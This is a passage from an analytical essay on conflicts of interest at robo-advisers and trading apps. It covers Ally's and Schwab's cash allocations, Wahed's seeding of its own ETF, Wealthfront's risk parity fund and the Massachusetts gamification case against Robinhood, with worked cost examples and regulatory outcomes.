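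Ally agreed to a censure, a cease-and-desist order and a $500,000 penalty, which goes to the US Treasury. It also had to send a copy of the order to every affected current and former client within 45 days, but the SEC did not order it to repay them. The penalty comes to about $6.25 per client, and a 0.30% advisory fee on all the assets Ally managed would bring in as much in about six weeks. The law firm nonetheless took the case as a sign that the SEC will still impose "meaningful penalties" for negligence.

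### What the cash costs the client

Suppose a client has $100,000 in a free robo-adviser account that holds 30% in cash, and that the affiliated bank earns 4% by lending the cash and pays the client 0.5%. The bank's margin of 3.5 percentage points on $30,000 comes to $1,050 a year. If the account held only 5% in cash, the bank would earn $175.

If the invested part of the account returns 6%, the client gives up 5.5 percentage points on the extra $25,000 in cash, or $1,375 a year. The bank receives $875 of this as additional margin. The firm doesn't receive the other $500, because the bank earns only 4% on its loans, compared with the 6% that investments return. The client pays no advisory fee, but the bank's total margin of $1,050 equals a fee of 1.05% of the account, compared with the 0.30% that Ally charges for its version with little cash.

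The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and the table below changes one assumption at a time. The 3.21% rate is what Schwab's clients earned on their cash from June 2026, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios® Sweep Program* (2026). The 13% loss is what a broad US bond fund suffered in 2022, according to InvestmentNews' *Controversial cash allocations in Schwab's robo protected clients in 2022*.

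| Assumption | Bank's yearly margin with 30% in cash | Effect on the client of holding 30% instead of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1,050 | Loses $1,375 |
| The extra cash replaces bonds that return 4% | $1,050 | Loses $875 |
| The bank pays 3.21% on cash | $237 | Loses about $698 |
| The investments lose 13% | $1,050 | Saves $3,375 |

When Schwab's service appeared, the main dispute was over what its cash allocation should be compared with. Adam Nash, who ran the rival robo-adviser Wealthfront, wrote that a 25-year-old earning $65,000 and saving 10% of it each year could retire with over $138,000 less because of a 6% cash allocation. *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios*, a post on the personal finance blog The Finance Buff, pointed out that this holds only if the cash would otherwise have gone into both stocks and bonds. The blogger thought the cash should be compared with bonds alone,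 because it is similar to a very short-term bond. *Cash Not King In Robo Portfolios*, an article on etf.com, agreed that Schwab's cash was probably replacing bonds and that Nash had overstated his case.

They were right about Nash's figure. If a firm moves a client's cash into shares, she will probably earn more but also take more risk, so the difference in return is not purely a cost of holding cash. Comparing cash with bonds is fairer and gives a smaller but still substantial cost. In the example, when the cash replaces bonds that return the same 4% as the bank's loans, the bank gains the entire $875 that the client loses.

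Backend Benchmarking, a research firm, opens real accounts at robo-advisers and tracks them. For *The Robo Report* (2021), it used the daily returns of its Schwab account, which had held about 10% in cash since 2015, to simulate two alternatives. Both invested the cash in the same bonds as the rest of the account, and one also charged a 0.30% management fee.

Over the six years to June 30, 2021, the real account returned 57.56%. The simulated account without cash returned 62.41%, or 59.55% after the fee. The cash therefore cost a client who started with $100,000 $4,850, and she would have earned $1,990 more if Schwab had invested the cash in bonds and charged her the fee. Backend Benchmarking applied these returns to the assets in the program and estimated that Schwab's clients earned $1.13 billion less than they would have without the cash, or $531 million less than with bonds and a fee.

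Schwab had disclosed that its bank earned about 0.97% a year on the program's cash after paying clients, well below the 3.5% margin in the illustrative example. Assuming that Schwab earned roughly 1% on a tenth of clients' assets, Backend Benchmarking calculated that it made about $185 million over the six years, compared with the $554 million that a 0.30% fee would have brought in. On these figures, clients gave up about six dollars for every dollar Schwab received.

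These estimates are rough. Backend Benchmarking applied the results of one moderately aggressive account to a program whose portfolios held between 6% and 30% in cash, and it used a recent margin for the whole period. It also assumed that Schwab would have attracted the same amount of money with a fee, which seems unlikely given how prominently Schwab advertised not having one. And bonds did well in those six years. Still, Backend Benchmarking avoided the mistake in Nash's comparison and found a large cost. The $187 million Schwab paid to settle was about as much as Backend Benchmarking estimated it had earned from the cash in six years.

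### The case for holding cash

Morningstar compared 16 robo-advisers and found that their portfolios typically hold up to 3% in cash. Schwab's averaged 13%, nearly twice the level in a typical mutual fund with a moderate mix of stocks and bonds. It was also more than four times the level in most target-date funds, which become more conservative as the client nears retirement. In June 2021, Backend Benchmarking's Schwab account held 9.99% in cash, while its accounts at SoFi and SigFig held 0.01% and 0.70%.

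In InvestmentNews' *Charles Schwab makes its case for using cash in its automated portfolios*, Schwab argued that critics of its cash allocation ignored risk when they assumed the cash would otherwise earn the same return as the rest of the portfolio. Results in 2022 gave this argument some support. US stocks fell 18.2%, bonds also fell, and Schwab's portfolio had the second-best one-year performance of the robo-advisers in that year's Robo Report. According to InvestmentNews, the report attributed this partly to cash and partly to Schwab's choice of funds.

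One good year for cash does not show that Schwab chose the right amount. When Schwab set the levels in 2015, it was not anticipating that stocks and bonds would fall together in 2022. Morningstar concluded that Schwab's cash helps its portfolios when markets decline but more often reduces long-term results. According to the etf.com article, the cash was also unlikely to serve as an emergency reserve, because clients who needed ready money would have to keep it elsewhere, such as in a bank.

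Cash suits some people. A client who will need her money in two years, or who would sell everything after a bad month, may be better off with 30% in cash than with 3%. Morningstar described Ally's Cash-Enhanced portfolios as meant for risk-averse customers who already keep most of their assets at the bank. The product is reasonable for those customers, but much harder to defend as the default for novice investors, some of whom were presumably young and saving for retirement.

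A free robo-adviser still has to pay for software, staff and regulatory compliance, and many clients dislike explicit fees. Earning a margin on deposits is not dishonest, and banks pay for free checking accounts the same way. A client with a small balance might even prefer giving up a little interest to paying a flat monthly fee.

Ally's clients can pay 0.30% a year and hold 2% of their portfolio in cash, or pay no fee and hold 30%. On $100,000, the fee is $300 a year, and the free version holds $28,000 more in cash. The free version is therefore cheaper only if the client's investments outperform her cash by less than about 1.1 percentage points a year. A client who expects stocks to do much better than cash over 20 years would expect to earn more by paying the fee. But she can make this comparison only if she understands that she pays for the free account by holding the extra cash.

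Both firms have since begun paying clients more interest on their cash. By January 2025, Schwab had tied its rate to the yield on one of its money market funds, which was 4.32% in mid-December 2024, and Ally was paying slightly less than the federal funds rate, the short-term rate at which banks lend to each other. Paying clients more reduces the bank's margin and therefore the firm's incentive to keep too much of their money in cash. Morningstar still called Schwab's allocations excessive and Ally's "egregious", because cash that earns a fair rate can still be the wrong investment for someone investing for decades.

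### Would the same allocation have been lawful with proper disclosure?

Ally's 30% cash allocation would probably have been lawful if Ally had disclosed its conflict of interest, at least for clients whom the allocation suited. The best evidence is that the SEC found a failure to disclose the conflict that lasted from September 2019 until August 2025, when Ally updated its brochure. Leffert reported in *Ally to pay $500,000 after SEC finds robo-advisor infractions* that Ally had to correct its marketing but did not have to change the product. NerdWallet's *Ally Invest Robo Portfolios Review 2026* (2026) still listed free management with 30% in cash. The law firm Stradley Ronon also described the breach as disclosure-based in the title of its summary, *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*.

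As with Ally, the SEC penalized Schwab for what it told clients and did not order it to hold less cash. Schwab had claimed to use a disciplined method and charge no hidden fees, and had not told clients how the cash would affect their returns. Its $135 million penalty was 270 times Ally's, perhaps partly because its program was far larger, it had specifically denied hidden fees in its advertising, and it had predicted the harm in its own analyses.

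Clients needed to know, among other things, why both firms had chosen their cash levels. Under *Capital Gains*, though, Ally would have had to disclose the conflict even if it had chosen 30% purely to protect nervous clients, because it would still have earned more from a higher cash level. Its statement about Modern Portfolio Theory would also have been misleading, because the theory had not produced the 30% figure.

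Even if a firm discloses a conflict, its advice must still be in the client's best interest. The SEC did not base either case on the quality of the advice, although the facts in both could have supported such a claim. Schwab's analyses predicted lower returns for the same risk, and Ally kept 30% of both aggressive and conservative clients' portfolios in cash. The SEC may have thought disclosure failures were easier to prove, because it could compare a firm's brochure with its internal records and would not have to show what portfolio each client should have had.

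A claim that the advice itself was bad would have been difficult to win against Schwab, because the portfolios offered diversified funds and automatic rebalancing at no explicit charge. Morningstar rated Schwab above average overall in 2025, although it criticized the cash holdings. A claim against Ally might have been stronger, because Ally recommended the high-cash account by default when it could have matched each client with one of its two products. Both cases were settled without a court ruling, and the findings in the Ally order do not bind any other firm.

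It is also unclear how much a firm has to disclose. After the period covered by its case, Schwab began stating in its brochure that it charged no advisory fee "in part because of the revenue Schwab Bank generates from the Cash Allocation", which it called an indirect cost of the program. This describes the conflict plainly, but Backend Benchmarking objected that investors still could not tell how much the cash was costing them, and that a service is not transparent if clients cannot tell what they pay for it.

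The SEC's public position on this was not entirely consistent. Grewal said in the Schwab case that advisers need to be transparent about how hidden fees affect clients' returns. In the Ally order, the SEC faulted the firm for not disclosing its conflict and its reasons for the 30%, but did not ask for an estimate of the cost. A firm cannot give an exact figure because nobody knows future returns, but it could easily show what the client would have earned in each of the past ten years if the portfolio had held less cash and the firm had charged a fee. Neither settlement required this comparison. One of the main disputes over the 2023 proposal was whether disclosure is enough for conflicts inside automated systems.

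### The June 2026 risk alert

On June 9, 2026, less than three months after the Ally settlement, the SEC's Division of Examinations returned to the subject of cash in a risk alert on advisers' economic conflicts of interest. Allensworth, Anderson and colleagues (2026) wrote in *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert on Investment Adviser Economic Conflicts* that examiners prioritize the financial incentives behind an adviser's recommendations and what the adviser tells clients about them.

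Cash management was one of the examiners' main concerns. They found that advisers had recommended cash sweep programs, which automatically move uninvested money into an interest-bearing account, without disclosing their own earnings from these programs. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), some of the programs used affiliated banks, and some advisers received a share of revenue that depended on how much cash their clients held. Others had an incentive to recommend accounts that paid clients less interest. Dinsmore's *Division of Examinations Shares Observations for Conflicts of Interest* (2026) notes that some advisers automatically placed clients' uninvested cash in these lower-interest accounts.

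These practices resemble those in the Schwab and Ally cases, but the conflict in a sweep program is usually about where the adviser puts leftover cash, whereas the Schwab and Ally conflicts were about how much of the portfolio was in cash. A robo-adviser can have both conflicts, and it could fully describe its sweep program without explaining why it kept so much of the portfolio in cash.

The alert created no new legal requirements, as Tang, Pugh and colleagues confirm in *SEC Risk Alert Puts Investment Adviser Conflicts of Interest Back in Focus* (2026). King & Spalding's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert on Investment Adviser Obligations* (2026) restates that advisers must either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully and fairly. The law firm Proskauer highlighted the examiners' concern about advisers who write that something "may" occur when they know it already does,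 a fault the SEC had criticized in its 2019 interpretation.

The alert, the second risk alert since Paul Atkins became chair, suggests that the SEC is still interested in how firms handle clients' cash after its change of leadership. In March, Bressler had questioned in *A Tale of Two Issues of Disclosure* (2026) whether the agency was still bringing cash sweep cases, because companies' public filings showed that it had closed some investigations. The Ally settlement showed that the agency was still bringing them, but the small penalty gives other firms a fairly weak financial reason to change.

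Examiners can sometimes recover money for clients without an enforcement case. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC exam risk alert* quotes the staff as saying that examinations in this area have often led advisers to return money to clients after errors in billing and fee calculations. Such errors are easy to correct because the contract states the right fee. Losses from excess cash are harder to measure because that requires deciding how much cash the client should have held and what the rest would have earned.

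## Robo-advisers that put clients into the firm's own funds

A robo-adviser that runs its own fund can earn money from a client twice, through the advisory fee and the fund's own fee. Schwab's conflict arose from the cash level it preset in its portfolios, whereas this one arises from the choice of products. The SEC's clearest case of this kind is its February 10, 2022 settlement with Wahed Invest, a New York robo-adviser that markets its portfolios as complying with Islamic law, or Shari'ah. In March 2021, Wahed reported 15,161 clients and $147 million under management. The facts of the case come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022), whose findings Wahed neither admitted nor denied.

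### What Wahed promised its clients

From at least September 2018 to July 2019, Wahed invested its clients' money in individual stocks from two Shari'ah-compliant S&P indexes. But on September 9, 2018, it announced on its website the launch of the "Wahed S&P Shariah Fund" and the "Wahed S&P Dividend Growth Fund", neither of which existed. It also released a video about the funds and said they would replace three of the mutual funds in clients' portfolios.

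US funds have to follow the Investment Company Act of 1940, which restricts how a fund's manager can deal with the fund. A basket of stocks can earn much the same return as a fund that holds them, but it doesn't carry this protection. The SEC found that Wahed had led clients to believe they would have it when they did not.

Wahed also promised to rebalance, which means trading to restore a portfolio's intended mix after prices have moved. Its brochure of March 20, 2019 stated that a portfolio "must be periodically rebalanced", and it advertised "Zero Rebalancing Fees". In fact it had no rebalancing policy, written or unwritten, and did no rebalancing at all until it moved clients into its new fund in July 2019. (The advertisement about fees was accurate, in a way.)

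### How clients' money seeded the new fund

In July 2019, Wahed launched its own fund, the Wahed FTSE USA Shariah ETF. In the days before the launch, it used its discretion over clients' accounts to sell their individual stocks. It then put the proceeds, more than $13 million, into the ETF as its initial capital. From then on, the ETF made up the stock portion of every robo-adviser account, which also held gold, cash and Islamic bonds.

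Wahed stood to collect additional fees from some of the accounts, and the clients' money would make the ETF more attractive to other investors. The second benefit was probably worth more. A fund that charges 0.50% a year, for example, earns only $65,000 on $13 million. Investors tend to avoid very small funds, which can be expensive to trade and may soon close. A firm that cannot use its clients' money to make a fund bigger has to find an outside backer or invest its own money.

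Wahed first disclosed the conflicts in a brochure dated July 31, after it had completed the initial transfer. It sent clients two emails in August. In one, it told them that a revised brochure was available and that it now advised the ETF. In the other, it told them that the ETF would be part of their portfolios. It didn't mention a conflict of interest in either email.

The timing was decisive because Wahed's clients could not consent to a transaction that had already happened. Even a client who left immediately after reading the July brochure would already have helped seed the fund.

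The SEC did not find that the ETF was a worse investment than the stocks it replaced. Some clients may have been better off, since they now owned a regulated fund and Wahed had not been rebalancing their stocks. That did not excuse Wahed, because under *Capital Gains* the SEC does not have to show that a conflict injured anyone.

### The violations and the penalty

The SEC found that Wahed had willfully violated section 206(2), as well as the advertising and compliance rules under section 206(4). Negligence is enough to violate either section. Under the compliance rule, the SEC faulted Wahed for lacking adequate written policies on disclosing conflicts or on selecting its own ETF for client portfolios. The selection finding is unusual because it concerns how the firm chose the product as well as what it told clients.

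The SEC also found that Wahed had no written policy on how to calculate the amounts for purification, a process in which investors give to charity any income from activities that Islam forbids. Wahed had advertised the process and sent clients annual purification reports.

Wahed agreed to a censure, a cease-and-desist order and a $300,000 penalty, payable in two installments. It had to hire an independent consultant to review its policies on marketing, conflicts and Shari'ah compliance, and to send the order to everyone who had been a client during the period. The SEC did not order it to repay any fees. The penalty was about $20 per client, roughly three times Ally's per-client figure, but it covered all the violations together, so the amount imposed for the conflict alone is unknown. The SEC also gave Wahed credit for cooperating and for changes it had already made, such as moving its marketing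 department to the United States.

### Wealthfront's risk parity fund

Wealthfront, a much larger robo-adviser in California, announced its own mutual fund on February 22, 2018, and said it had designed the strategy to replicate the All Weather fund of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater (Wealthfront, 2018). Wealthfront had earlier criticized its competitors for selling their own products (InvestmentNews, *Wealthfront creates in-house mutual fund to introduce risk parity strategy*, 2018).

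Risk parity means dividing a portfolio so that each type of asset contributes the same amount of risk. If stocks are three times as volatile as bonds, a risk parity fund would hold three dollars of bonds for every dollar of stocks. Because such a mix has a low expected return, these funds usually borrow or use derivatives to raise it.

Wealthfront moved up to 20% of the holdings in taxable accounts of more than $100,000 into the fund unless the client logged in to the app and opted out, according to Financial Planning's *Wealthfront’s new hedge fund style product is down about 5%* (2019). Clients had two weeks to opt out. The fund charged 0.50% a year on top of Wealthfront's 0.25% advisory fee.

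In its blog post about the fund, Wealthfront told clients that their average fund costs would rise by 0.08 percentage points. This is plausible, because a 0.50% fee on a fifth of the account adds 0.10 points, and the client no longer pays fees on the funds that the new one replaced. On a $100,000 account, the increase is about $80 a year. Wealthfront had been earning $250 a year in advisory fees from that account, and the fund's fee added $100, or 40%, before the costs of running the fund.

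Many clients complained. A writer on the investment blog Pragmatic Capitalism objected that the switch would increase clients' fees and trigger taxes, and that Wealthfront could no longer claim to be "a pure fiduciary". The writer was right about taxes, since a client who did nothing could owe tax on a sale she had never requested. But the fiduciary objection goes too far, because a fiduciary may use its own fund if it meets the usual conditions of disclosure, consent and suitability. Micah Hauptman of the Consumer Federation of America criticized the default enrollment, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront risk parity fund accused of underperforming* (2018).

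On April 18, less than two months after the launch, Wealthfront cut the fee from 0.50% to 0.25%. It said the fund had almost $500 million and was nearing the size at which it could afford to charge less. In Financial Planning's *Wealthfront cuts fees on risk parity fund after user backlash*, chief executive Andy Rachleff said the firm had expected clients to compare the original fee with those of other risk parity products, but they compared it with ETF fees. Bridgewater also charged 0.50% and required a $100 million account, and the asset manager AQR charged more than twice as much.

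Wealthfront was replacing some of the cheap ETFs its clients already owned, whereas Rachleff's comparison would make sense for someone shopping for a risk parity fund. Default enrollment presumably also explains much of the fund's rapid growth. Like Wahed, Wealthfront used existing clients' money to build up a new product, but on a far larger scale and after telling them.

The fund then lost more than 9% between late January and mid-May 2018. Zweig observed in a Wall Street Journal column, *When Your Investing Robot Has a Mind of Its Own*, that few people would keep adding money to a new investment after such a loss, but that Wealthfront's program was doing so. By October the fund was down 8.65% since February, while AQR's was down 2.55%, according to InvestmentNews. Wealthfront replied that a few months were too short to judge a long-term strategy, and that the two funds targeted different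 levels of volatility. Both replies are reasonable. The fund's returns, good or bad, are not evidence of whether Wealthfront chose it for its own benefit or for its clients'.

No regulator appears to have brought a public case over Wealthfront's fund. SEC examinations are confidential, so examiners may have raised it with the firm privately. A case would have been harder to bring than the one against Wahed, because Wealthfront announced the fund and its fee and let clients opt out. The SEC could still have asked whether a client who ignored a message for two weeks had consented.

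### What studies have found about affiliated funds

It is hard to tell how often robo-advisers favor their own funds. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) states that robo-advisers' portfolios "often privilege proprietary funds", and *Agentic AI* (2026) lists affiliated ETFs among the revenue sources of many platforms, particularly those connected to large financial institutions. Both statements are general descriptions rather than measurements. No published study seems to compare the cost or performance of affiliated and unaffiliated funds across robo-advisers' portfolios.

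In *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios* (2020), Boreiko and Massarotti compared the recommendations of 53 platforms in the US and Germany and found large differences even for the same type of investor. A firm's expertise in an asset class seemed to influence how much of it the firm recommended. The finding does not show whether a bond specialist, for example, would recommend more bonds because it profits from them or because it sincerely believes in them.

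Better evidence comes from similar settings. *Index Disruption* (Kahraman, Li and Limburg, 2025) examines passive US stock ETFs from 2012 to 2020, focusing on "self-indexed" ETFs, which track an index created by the issuer or an affiliate. When the issuer was also an investment adviser, its self-indexed ETFs charged about 20% more than its other ETFs and performed no better. When the issuer only managed funds, fees did not differ significantly, which suggests that the advisory business, not self-indexing itself, led to the higher fees.

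Kahraman and colleagues also looked for signs that advisers were promoting these funds to their own clients. Issuers reported holding 14% of the shares of their self-indexed ETFs, compared with 2% for ETFs that tracked outside indexes, and most of the gap came from issuers that were also advisers. Some of those shares were probably in clients' accounts, but the filings do not separate them from the firms' own holdings. The extra cost is small in dollars, since raising a 0.10% fee by 20% adds $20 a year on $100,000. The study also covers only some affiliated funds. Wahed's ETF, for example, would not count as self-indexed, because FTSE Russell, an outside company, maintains its index.

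Brogaard, Gerasimova and Liu studied model portfolios, which are ready-made lists of funds that asset managers supply to financial advisers. InvestmentNews' *Boom in model portfolios slammed in new paper* reported their finding that the managers tended to include their own ETFs, which on average had higher fees and lower past returns than unaffiliated ones. The affiliated ETFs did not perform better afterwards either. Summarizing the research, Swedroe concluded that the conflicts affect the quality of the recommendations. A robo-adviser's portfolios are much like model portfolios, except that no human adviser can decline to use them.

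*Conflicts of Interest among Affiliated Financial Advisors in 401(k) Plans* (Bazley, Cici and Liao, 2025) found that advisers affiliated with a workplace retirement plan's recordkeeper, the company that administers its accounts, steered savers into proprietary funds and reduced their returns. Unaffiliated advisers had no similar effect. The affiliated advisers also did not significantly lower administrative fees or improve diversification.

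Based on these studies, some robo-advisers probably favor their own funds at a cost to clients. The studies cannot show how large that cost is, because robo-advisers compete heavily on price and often use index funds, which leaves less room for expensive products.

### When the in-house fund is cheaper

An in-house fund can also be the cheapest one available. In 2015, Schwab's index ETFs charged an average of 0.16% a year and Vanguard's charged 0.13%, compared with an industry average of 0.58%, according to InvestmentNews' *Vanguard snubs outsiders in digital advice* (2015). Schwab's robo-adviser used 14 of its own ETFs and 12 Vanguard products, while Vanguard planned to use only its own funds. Ron Rhoades, a professor of financial planning, thought Vanguard's conflict was much smaller because the company did not have to generate profits for shareholders.

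Fidelity went further on price by using Fidelity funds that charge no fees in its robo-adviser, Fidelity Go, as Morningstar's *The Best Robo-Advisors of 2025* (2025) notes. The firm therefore earns no extra fund fees by choosing one of them over another. Morningstar ranked Fidelity Go and Vanguard Digital Advisor among the best robo-advisers that year, partly for their low costs. Actively managed in-house funds can also do well. One of T. Rowe Price's helped the firm's robo-adviser achieve the best three-year performance in one edition of The Robo Report, although a single successful fund may just have been lucky.

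The largest study on this side is Rossi and Utkus's *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, which covers more than 80,000 people who had managed their own investments before joining Vanguard's service, a combination of software and human advisers. After joining, they held more index funds and less cash, paid lower fees and earned better returns for the risk they took, according to a presentation by Rossi and Utkus. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant there to use the data. A more important limitation than these ties is that the study compares clients' results with how they had done on their own, not with how they would have done with a robo-adviser free to choose any company's funds.

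Morningstar's *Are Robo-Advisors Still Worth It?* sensibly accepts in-house funds if they are sound and reasonably priced. An adviser still has to disclose the conflict even when its own fund is the cheapest, because it has a reason to choose that fund regardless of price, and the price may rise later.

### Disloyalty and false claims about a service

Wahed made false claims about its service, advertising funds that did not exist and rebalancing that never took place. It was also disloyal to its clients, using their money to launch its own ETF without asking them.

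Accurate disclosure corrects a false claim, but it does not remove a firm's incentive to put its own interest first. If Wahed had admitted that it never rebalanced, clients could have complained only about poor service. But even if it had announced its plan for the ETF in advance, it would still have had that incentive, and someone would still have had to check whether the ETF suited each client.

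The law obscures this difference because the SEC can treat both an undisclosed conflict and a false claim as fraud under section 206(2). Anyone who simply counts the SEC's cases against robo-advisers will therefore overestimate how often it has caught a firm using its software against clients. Several of the best-known orders punished misstatements, not self-dealing by algorithm:

- Wealthfront's order of December 2018 did not concern the risk parity fund; the SEC found that the firm had falsely told clients it monitored all their accounts for wash sales, repurchases that can cancel the tax benefit of selling at a loss.
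- Hedgeable settled the same day over misleading performance figures that it had based on fewer than 4% of its client accounts.
- Betterment agreed in April 2023 to pay $9 million over misstatements and omissions about its tax-loss harvesting, including how often its software checked accounts for losses.
- Delphia settled in March 2024 over its false claim that it used clients' data in machine learning to choose investments.
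- Global Predictions settled at the same time over false claims that included calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

Wahed settled a second case in November 2024. According to the SEC's summary (2024), the firm had advertised paid endorsements from professional athletes without the required disclosures and had shown hypothetical performance to the public without the required policies.

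## Trading apps that prompt customers to trade

A trading app leaves investment decisions to its customers, so its owner cannot raise their cash holdings or move their money into an in-house fund as a robo-adviser can. But the owner can influence how often they trade and what they buy. Many apps charge no commission and instead earn money through payment for order flow, in which a market maker (a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell shares) pays the broker-dealer behind the app for sending it customers' orders.

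Suppose a market maker buys shares at $10.00, sells them at $10.02, and pays the broker 20 cents per order out of the difference. The broker earns 20 cents from a customer who buys an index fund once and keeps it, $9.60 a year from one who trades four times a month, and about $200 a year from one who trades four times a day. If a new notification leads a million customers to make one extra trade a month, the broker earns another $2.4 million a year, whether or not the trades are good for the customers.

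The payments also give the broker a reason to send orders to the market maker that pays it most instead of the one that offers customers the best price. Prompts to trade affect the number of orders rather than where the broker sends them.

Notifications, rankings and rewards meant to engage retail investors are known as digital engagement practices. Regulation Best Interest covers them only if they amount to recommendations, and a general notification that names no stock probably does not. Massachusetts tried to police such prompts under its own law.

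### The 2020 complaint against Robinhood

On December 16, 2020, Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth William Galvin, whose office regulates securities in the state, charged Robinhood Financial, the broker-dealer behind the Robinhood app. The case was the office's first enforcement action under a new fiduciary rule for brokers, according to its *Galvin Charges Robinhood Over Gamification and Options Trading* (2020).

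Robinhood had grown from about one million accounts in 2016 to about 13 million by May 2020, and its median customer was 31. According to the Massachusetts Securities Division's complaint, *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC*, the company had a conflict of interest because it earned revenue from payment for order flow instead of commissions, so it received more when customers traded more. The state alleged that Robinhood used gamification, meaning features borrowed from games, to get customers to trade more.

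Robinhood's home screen showed new customers a list of stocks that the company had chosen because they were popular with its other customers. The app offered 30 more lists, including "100 Most Popular" and "Top Movers", which showed the stocks whose prices were changing most. Robinhood did not check whether the stocks suited the people who saw them. The state compared Robinhood to a broker who hands a customer a list, pretends to be surprised when she buys from it, and then denies having recommended anything.

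Robinhood customers who had not yet traded might receive a notification that began "Choosing stocks is hard" and linked to the Top Movers list. Another read "Can't decide which stocks to buy?" and linked to the 100 Most Popular list. Neither notification named a stock, and Robinhood did not tailor either list to the customer. Judged separately, neither the notifications nor the lists look like recommendations under the usual test, but together they took a hesitant beginner to a ready-made selection of stocks in one tap.

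The state also objected to the digital confetti that fell on the screen after a trade, and to a waitlist for a new cash management feature. Customers could move up the waitlist by tapping a picture of a debit card up to 1,000 times a day. Robinhood earned nothing directly from the tapping, but it brought customers back to the app every day.

According to the complaint, at least 670 customers with little or no investment experience averaged five or more trades a day. The most active made 12,748 trades in just over six months, or about 92 a day, and probably had reasons to trade other than the app's confetti. These figures are weak evidence that the prompts worked. Massachusetts customers held 486,598 accounts, so even if all 670 lived there, they were only about 0.14% of the total. The state did not report how often a typical customer traded, or compare customers who received a prompt with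 similar ones who did not.

The complaint also alleged that Robinhood had as many as 70 outages and disruptions in 2020, and that it approved options trading for at least 680 Massachusetts customers who did not meet its own criteria. These allegations were mainly about poor service and supervision, but the same settlement covered them.

### The state's fiduciary rule for brokers

Galvin had urged the SEC to hold brokers to the same fiduciary standard as advisers. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest instead, he wrote a state rule, which Massachusetts adopted in March 2020 and began enforcing that September. His office relied on studies showing that many investors did not understand the difference between brokers and advisers.

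Under the rule, a broker-dealer owes a customer duties of care and loyalty when it gives investment advice or recommends a strategy, an account or a trade. It must disclose all material conflicts of interest, make every reasonably practicable effort to avoid them, eliminate those it cannot reasonably avoid, and mitigate those it can neither avoid nor eliminate. It must give advice without regard to anyone's interests except the customer's.

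Under the rule, "[d]isclosing conflicts alone does not meet or demonstrate the duty of loyalty". As written, the Massachusetts rule therefore required more of brokers than the SEC requires of advisers, who can often meet their duty by disclosing a conflict and getting the client's consent.

But the state's rule, though stricter than the SEC's, also applies only when the broker gives advice or makes a recommendation. Galvin argued that Robinhood's lists and engagement strategies amounted to recommendations. Robinhood replied that it was a "self-directed" brokerage and did not recommend anything.

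### Robinhood's challenge and the 2023 ruling

Robinhood sued in April 2021 to have the rule declared invalid. Judge Michael Ricciuti of the Suffolk County Superior Court ruled in its favor in March 2022, according to NAPA, finding that Galvin had exceeded his authority. The Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, reversed that decision on August 25, 2023.

The Massachusetts securities act prohibits "unethical or dishonest conduct or practices" in the securities business without listing them, and lets the Secretary define terms. Justice Wendlandt explained in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth & another* (2023) that the legislature had left this gap for the Secretary to fill. Robinhood argued that the phrase referred to existing industry norms, under which brokers owed customers a lesser duty than advisers did. The court answered that brokers had themselves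 abandoned those norms by expanding into advice, marketing themselves as advisers, and in some cases replacing commissions with payment for order flow.

Robinhood pointed out that the act also aims to make state securities laws uniform and coordinate them with federal regulation. The court held that these aims did not require Galvin to copy the SEC's policy.

Robinhood also relied on *Patsos v. First Albany Corp.*, a 2001 case in which the same court had said that a broker who only carries out a customer's orders generally does not owe the customer broad fiduciary duties. The court decided that the new rule did not override the common-law protections available to investors. It also rejected the arguments that the legislature had delegated too much power to Galvin and that Regulation Best Interest preempted the state rule.

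The ruling therefore confirmed that a state can hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they give advice. The parties disputed whether Robinhood's app had in fact given any advice, and Wendlandt noted in a footnote that the court did not need to resolve that factual question. The case went back for further proceedings, but Robinhood settled less than five months later. No court or hearing officer in the case decided whether a popularity list or a notification was a recommendation.

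### What Robinhood agreed to in 2024

In January 2024, Robinhood accepted a censure and a $7.5 million fine in a settlement with the Massachusetts Securities Division, *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC* (2024). The settlement also resolved an investigation into a 2021 data breach that exposed the names, email addresses or phone numbers of about 117,000 Massachusetts consumers. Robinhood admitted the facts about the breach but neither admitted nor denied those about the app. The total fine was about $15 for each Massachusetts account the state had counted in 2020.

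The table shows how the order treats the main features for Massachusetts customers, along with the payments behind them.

| Feature | Treatment in the 2024 order |
|---|---|
| Lists based on Robinhood's own data, such as "100 Most Popular" | Allowed with a disclosure that they do not directly reflect the overall market |
| General notifications that promote a particular list | Permanent ban |
| Notifications about price changes in a customer's own stocks | No specific restriction |
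| Confetti or other celebrations tied to how often a customer trades | Permanent ban |
| Tapping to move up a waitlist | Permanent ban |
| Free stock revealed by "scratching off" a digital ticket | Permanent ban on features of this kind that mimic games of chance |
| Emojis in messages about a transaction | Robinhood must remove them |
| Payment for order flow | No restriction |

Robinhood had already dropped the confetti and the scratch-off ticket in spring 2021, and the notifications about lists by January 2022. The bans therefore mostly prevent it from bringing old features back. Robinhood also had to hire a consultant to review, among other things, whether it had adequate policies for using lists and engagement practices with inexperienced Massachusetts customers. The state originally sought restitution for customers and the surrender of profits, but the order requires neither.

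The order also corrects the complaint's allegation that confetti fell after every trade, describing it instead as falling after a customer's first. This makes the feature look less serious, because a single celebration rewards customers for starting to trade rather than for trading often.

Massachusetts found unethical conduct and a failure to supervise, and faulted Robinhood for developing its engagement features without procedures reasonably designed to supervise them. The order does not cite the fiduciary rule among the violations. In a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*, Robinhood stressed that the state had not found that the features themselves violated the regulations or negatively influenced customers. This is a fair reading as to the fiduciary rule, but the state still treated using such features without adequate supervision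 as a violation.

A broker that wants to avoid a similar case would therefore be wise to have someone review its notifications before sending them, although the reviewer would still work for a firm that earns more when customers trade more.

### Experiments on points, lists and notifications

The complaint had no comparison group, but later research by regulators in Canada and the UK did. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, on a randomized trial of 2,430 Canadians. Each received $10,000 in simulated money and could trade up to six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. The OSC paid participants more if their final balance was higher, so they had a reason to trade carefully.

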